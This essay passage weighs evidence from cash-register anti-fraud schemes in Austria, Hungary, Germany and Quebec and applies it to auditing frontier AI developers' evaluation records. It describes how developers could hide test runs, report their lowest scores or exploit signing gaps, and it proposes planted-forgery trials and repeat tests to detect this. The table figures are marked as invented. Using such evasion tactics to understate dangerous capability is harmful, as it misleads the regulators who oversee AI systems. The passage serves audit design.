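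The ministry also judged the reform largely successful because it had carried out all the measures. The Budgetdienst criticised the ministry for mostly repeating planned values instead of measuring results. In May 2026, Marterbauer told parliament that the ministry planned no further evaluation of the till requirement.

The EUR 300 million is weak evidence of what digital signatures achieved, because Austrian tills did not need them until April 2017. In 2016 the law required only a till and a receipt. The revenue forecast, in a 2015 impact assessment published by the Austrian Parliament, also combined the tills with other measures, including access to bank information during tax audits.

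### Comparing Hungarian companies

The Hungarian research is more informative because it follows individual companies. In 2013 and 2014 the government made online tills compulsory in some sectors, and 100,000 companies installed almost 200,000 of them. *The Effect of the Introduction of Online Cash Registers on Reported Turnover* (Lovics, Szőke and colleagues, 2019), published by Hungary's central bank, found that the tills increased reported turnover by 23% among small retailers and 35.1% among small hotels and restaurants. The effect was smaller in medium-sized companies, and among large ones it was significant only in hotels and restaurants.

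Four of the researchers published a revised study in *Digitalization against tax evasion* (Tóth, Ván and colleagues, 2025), using two kinds of statistical model. A fixed-effects model compares each company with its own past, so lasting differences between a kiosk and a supermarket do not distort the result. In an event study, researchers line companies up by the date they installed the till and look for a jump around that date. When installation dates differ, this helps separate the till's effect from that of a good tourist season, which should lift every company's sales at once.

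The method assumes that a new till does not change how a company operates. That could be wrong if, for example, the till also stopped staff from pocketing cash. Recorded sales would then rise even if the owner had never evaded tax. Staff theft seems unlikely to explain all of the 35% increase, but it might explain part of it.

The effect on VAT was smaller, because large companies pay most of the tax and changed their reporting least. This does not necessarily contradict the OECD's figure of 15%. A shop with sales of 100 and purchases of 80 pays VAT on the difference, 20. If it reports sales of 105 and the same purchases, its turnover rises by 5% but its VAT by 25%. The shops' suppliers also reported more turnover, perhaps because shops that declared all their sales now needed invoices for all their stock.

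Frontier AI developers have more in common with large companies, where the tills had the least effect. Large retailers may have hidden few sales even before the controls, since many employees would have had to know. A large AI developer can hide a test run with the help of one or two engineers, so its size is less reassurance that it reports every run.

### How evasion moved

German businesses still used about 114,000 open cash drawers alongside 2.2 million electronic tills, according to a June draft law from the finance ministry, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2026). The ministry considers the drawers an increased risk because undeclared sales are harder to prove. Its draft would require businesses with a turnover above EUR 100,000 to use an electronic till. The cabinet approved a bill on compulsory tills on 23 September 2026,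 with digital receipts planned from 2028, according to beck-aktuell's *Maßnahme gegen Steuerhinterziehung* (2026).

The draft also proposes up to five years in prison for using, advertising or selling programs that alter recorded sales or fail to pass them straight to the security device. The second kind of program exploits the gap between when the till records a sale and when the device signs it. An evaluation harness would exploit a similar gap if it held back a run from signing until someone had seen the score.

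Some evasion in Quebec involved false bills. In April 2014, Revenu Québec brought 391 charges against the company behind Pho Cali, a Montreal restaurant, according to the trade site RestoEnLigne. The charges included making false statements and printing bills on a device other than the approved one. The fines came to CAD 796,261, more than half the total the agency had levied on all restaurants between September 2010 and October 2012.

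In Austria, a software distributor sold restaurants across the country three till programs for hiding sales, which it advertised in English and several Asian languages. Two deleted sales and renumbered the rest. The third hid sales through the tip function and passed only 10% to the sales table. Investigators seized the customer files and pursued 24 major cases, claiming about EUR 12.6 million, according to the Austrian finance ministry's *Office for Combating Fraud brought more than 154 million euros*. In March 2025, a Vienna court fined the distributor EUR 2 million and imposed a two-year suspended prison sentence. The ministry did not say when the restaurants had hidden the sales, so some of the fraud may predate compulsory signatures.

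A similar case followed in January 2026, nearly nine years after Austria made signatures compulsory. About 200 officers visited some 50 Austrian restaurants and arrested a software developer, according to Sales Data Controller's *Austria cash registers*, a page on a vendor's site. The page also reports that investigators later found the software in more than 150 establishments, where it deleted invoices or disguised sales as tips. The earlier case had involved both methods.

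Foreign providers of online suppression services are harder to prosecute, and the OECD notes that their work may leave no sign that the owner was involved.

Penalty statistics cannot show whether evasion is rising. According to Marterbauer, Austrian authorities imposed 172 penalties for breaches of the till and record-keeping rules in 2021 and 635 in 2025, while checks rose only from 10,451 to 13,290. Owners may have cheated more, or inspectors may have chosen better targets or become stricter. Strictness can make a large difference. In 2016, when inspectors were reportedly satisfied if a business had a till at all, about 25,000 checks produced just EUR 10,000 in fines.

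### The cost to honest businesses

According to RestoEnLigne, François Meunier of Quebec's restaurant association complained that the sealed modules targeted honest restaurateurs as much as dishonest ones. He was right, but the agency could not know in advance which restaurants were honest, and requiring the modules only of convicted owners would have missed cheats who had not been caught.

The OECD put the price of a device at anything from under EUR 30 to around EUR 1,000. *Registrierkasse* (Kainz, Kolm and Fürtbauer, 2026), a parliamentary question from three opposition members, puts the usual cost of a simple till with signature protection in Austria at EUR 400 to 1,000, before maintenance and updates. The members also objected that software makers and businesses had to upgrade repeatedly because many specifications were unfinished when the rules took effect.

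Marterbauer replied that the ministry had no data on the total cost and could not responsibly estimate it. A rough estimate is EUR 100 to 250 million, based on the about 250,000 tills registered in Austria in August 2017 and a price of EUR 400 to 1,000 each. This is less than the estimated extra revenue from one year. The true figure may be lower because many businesses already owned a till and needed only an upgrade.

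The comparison makes the scheme look worthwhile for the state, but an honest café has to pay for its till even though it already paid all the tax it owed. The café benefits mainly if the scheme stops a dishonest competitor from undercutting its prices. The till may also deter theft by staff and shorten audits.

Austria has since eased the rules for the smallest traders. In November 2025, the market traders' section of the Wirtschaftskammer Österreich (2025), the national chamber of commerce, complained that the government had left promised till reforms out of a new anti-fraud bill. According to Fiscal Solutions' *Austria's Cash Register Package 2026*, the government presented a package on 10 December that raised an exemption threshold for outdoor sales from EUR 30,000 to 45,000 and let businesses issue digital receipts. The higher threshold saves small traders money but leaves more sales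 unrecorded by tills.

Germany's Federal Ministry of Finance expects its reform to cost businesses EUR 98.7 million once and then save them EUR 88.9 million a year, mostly through digital receipts. It gives no estimate of how much extra tax the reform would bring in.

### Which mechanism did the work

The strongest evidence for any single mechanism is for enlisting customers, because São Paulo's rewards for receipts did not depend on a new sealed device. The Hungarian studies separate the effect of introducing online tills from general economic trends. But those tills both stored sales securely and sent them to the tax authority, so the studies cannot show whether secure storage alone would have worked.

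Austria made signatures compulsory eleven months after it made tills compulsory, but compliance was too uneven for a simple comparison to show the effect of signatures. In August 2017, a manager at a software supplier estimated that 20-30% of the businesses concerned still had no compliant system. Inspectors' checks fell by 72% between 2019 and 2022, but the pandemic closed restaurants during the same period, which would hide any effect of fewer checks on reported sales.

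None of the national totals isolates software approval. They also cannot show how much of the gain came from fear of inspection.

A tax authority could have separated some of these effects by randomly choosing which restaurants got each measure first. It could have given one group the device, inspected a second group more often, done both in a third and neither in a fourth. After six months, the differences in reported sales would have shown what each measure contributed. An AI authority cannot do this with a handful of developers, but each may carry out thousands of test runs, and the authority can vary the controls from run to run.

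### Planting false records

Evaluation records bring in no tax, so an authority needs another way to find out whether its controls work. The most direct is to falsify some records on purpose and see whether the auditors notice:

1. A test team writes a list of alterations and gives the regulator a fingerprint of it.
2. With the developer's consent, the team makes the changes on a separate copy of the evaluation system. It might edit a transcript, delete a run, carry out another without a run number or load different weights.
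3. The auditors examine altered and untouched records without knowing which are which.
4. The team reveals the list and counts the alterations the auditors found, those they missed and their false alarms.

The fingerprint prevents anyone from adding to the list later, for example to pass off a real forgery as part of the exercise.

These trials can also test each control separately. The team gives different groups of auditors different evidence about the same kinds of alteration. The results below are invented:

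| Evidence the auditors had | Edited transcripts found, out of 20 | Unregistered runs found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Logs alone | 6 | 0 |
| Logs and outside fingerprints | 20 | 0 |
| Logs and computing records | 6 | 13 |
| All three | 20 | 13 |

With results like these, an authority would know that the fingerprints exposed edits but did not help with missing runs, and that it should spend money on the computing records next.

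Small trials can give too much confidence. If auditors find all 20 edited transcripts, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, because an auditor with that rate would find all 20 about 5% of the time. As with samples of transcripts, auditors would need to find 59 out of 59 to support a claim that their detection rate is at least 95%.

False alarms matter as well. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are false, and the auditors flag 90% of the false records and 5% of the genuine ones. They will flag nine false records and about 50 genuine ones, so roughly six out of seven flags will be wrong, and developers would soon stop taking them seriously.

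The trials cover only the tricks that the test team thinks of. The authority should therefore invite the developer's engineers, who know the system best, to design some of the alterations, and pay a reward for any that go undetected. AI agents could help the engineers look for weaknesses. Even so, a good result would not show how often anyone cheats in practice.

### Reading the pattern in repeat tests

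Repeat tests provide evidence about real records. If the auditor uses a 95% tolerance, about 10 out of 200 honest repeats should fall outside it. If 30 do, something is wrong with the records, the settings or the tolerance.

The average difference can also reveal hidden runs. Suppose the developer whose model solves 20% of dangerous tasks wants a low score. If it secretly runs 100 tasks ten times and submits the lowest score, it will report about 14% on average. The auditor's repeats will average 20%, about six points higher. If the developer submits its only run each time, the differences should average close to zero.

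A six-point gap in a single repeat would prove nothing, but over 20 different tests an honest developer's average gap should be within about 2.5 points of zero. An average gap of six points would stand out even if every log were genuine.

The calculation assumes equally hard tasks, a random choice of tests and a developer that cheats habitually. If the developer hides runs in one test out of 20, the average gap falls to 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The authority should therefore repeat the tests used for release decisions many times, regardless of the average gap.

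If the gaps shrink after the scheme begins, developers may be hiding fewer runs or describing their settings better. Either change would make the scores more reliable, but only a drop in hidden runs would show that the scheme deterred cheating.

### Counting corrections and the errors that remain

The number of corrections is as ambiguous as the number of Austrian penalties. A rise in the first year may mean auditors are finding old mistakes, and a fall may mean they have stopped looking. It helps to record who found each error, how long it went uncorrected and whether the correction hurt the developer. If journalists or users keep finding errors in results that have passed an audit, the audits are not working.

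Two auditors can estimate how many errors both of them have missed. Suppose they independently examine the same records. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, of which six are the same. The second auditor therefore found half of the errors known to the first. If it found half of all errors, the total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the auditors found 16 errors, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total if some errors are hard for every auditor to find, as a skilful forgery is likely to be.

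The authority should also measure the scheme's burden, including engineers' time, release delays and runs lost when a signing device fails. Austria's finance ministry had no cost data to give parliament ten years after the tills became compulsory. An AI authority could avoid this by requiring developers to report the burden from the start, and by collecting repeat-test results for a few months before the controls take effect.

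Someone other than the authority should then judge the results against targets set in advance. The targets should measure how reliable the records are, for example whether 95% of planted deletions are found within a week. Counting the developers that have installed a signing module would repeat the Austrian ministry's mistake of treating the introduction of a control as proof that it worked.
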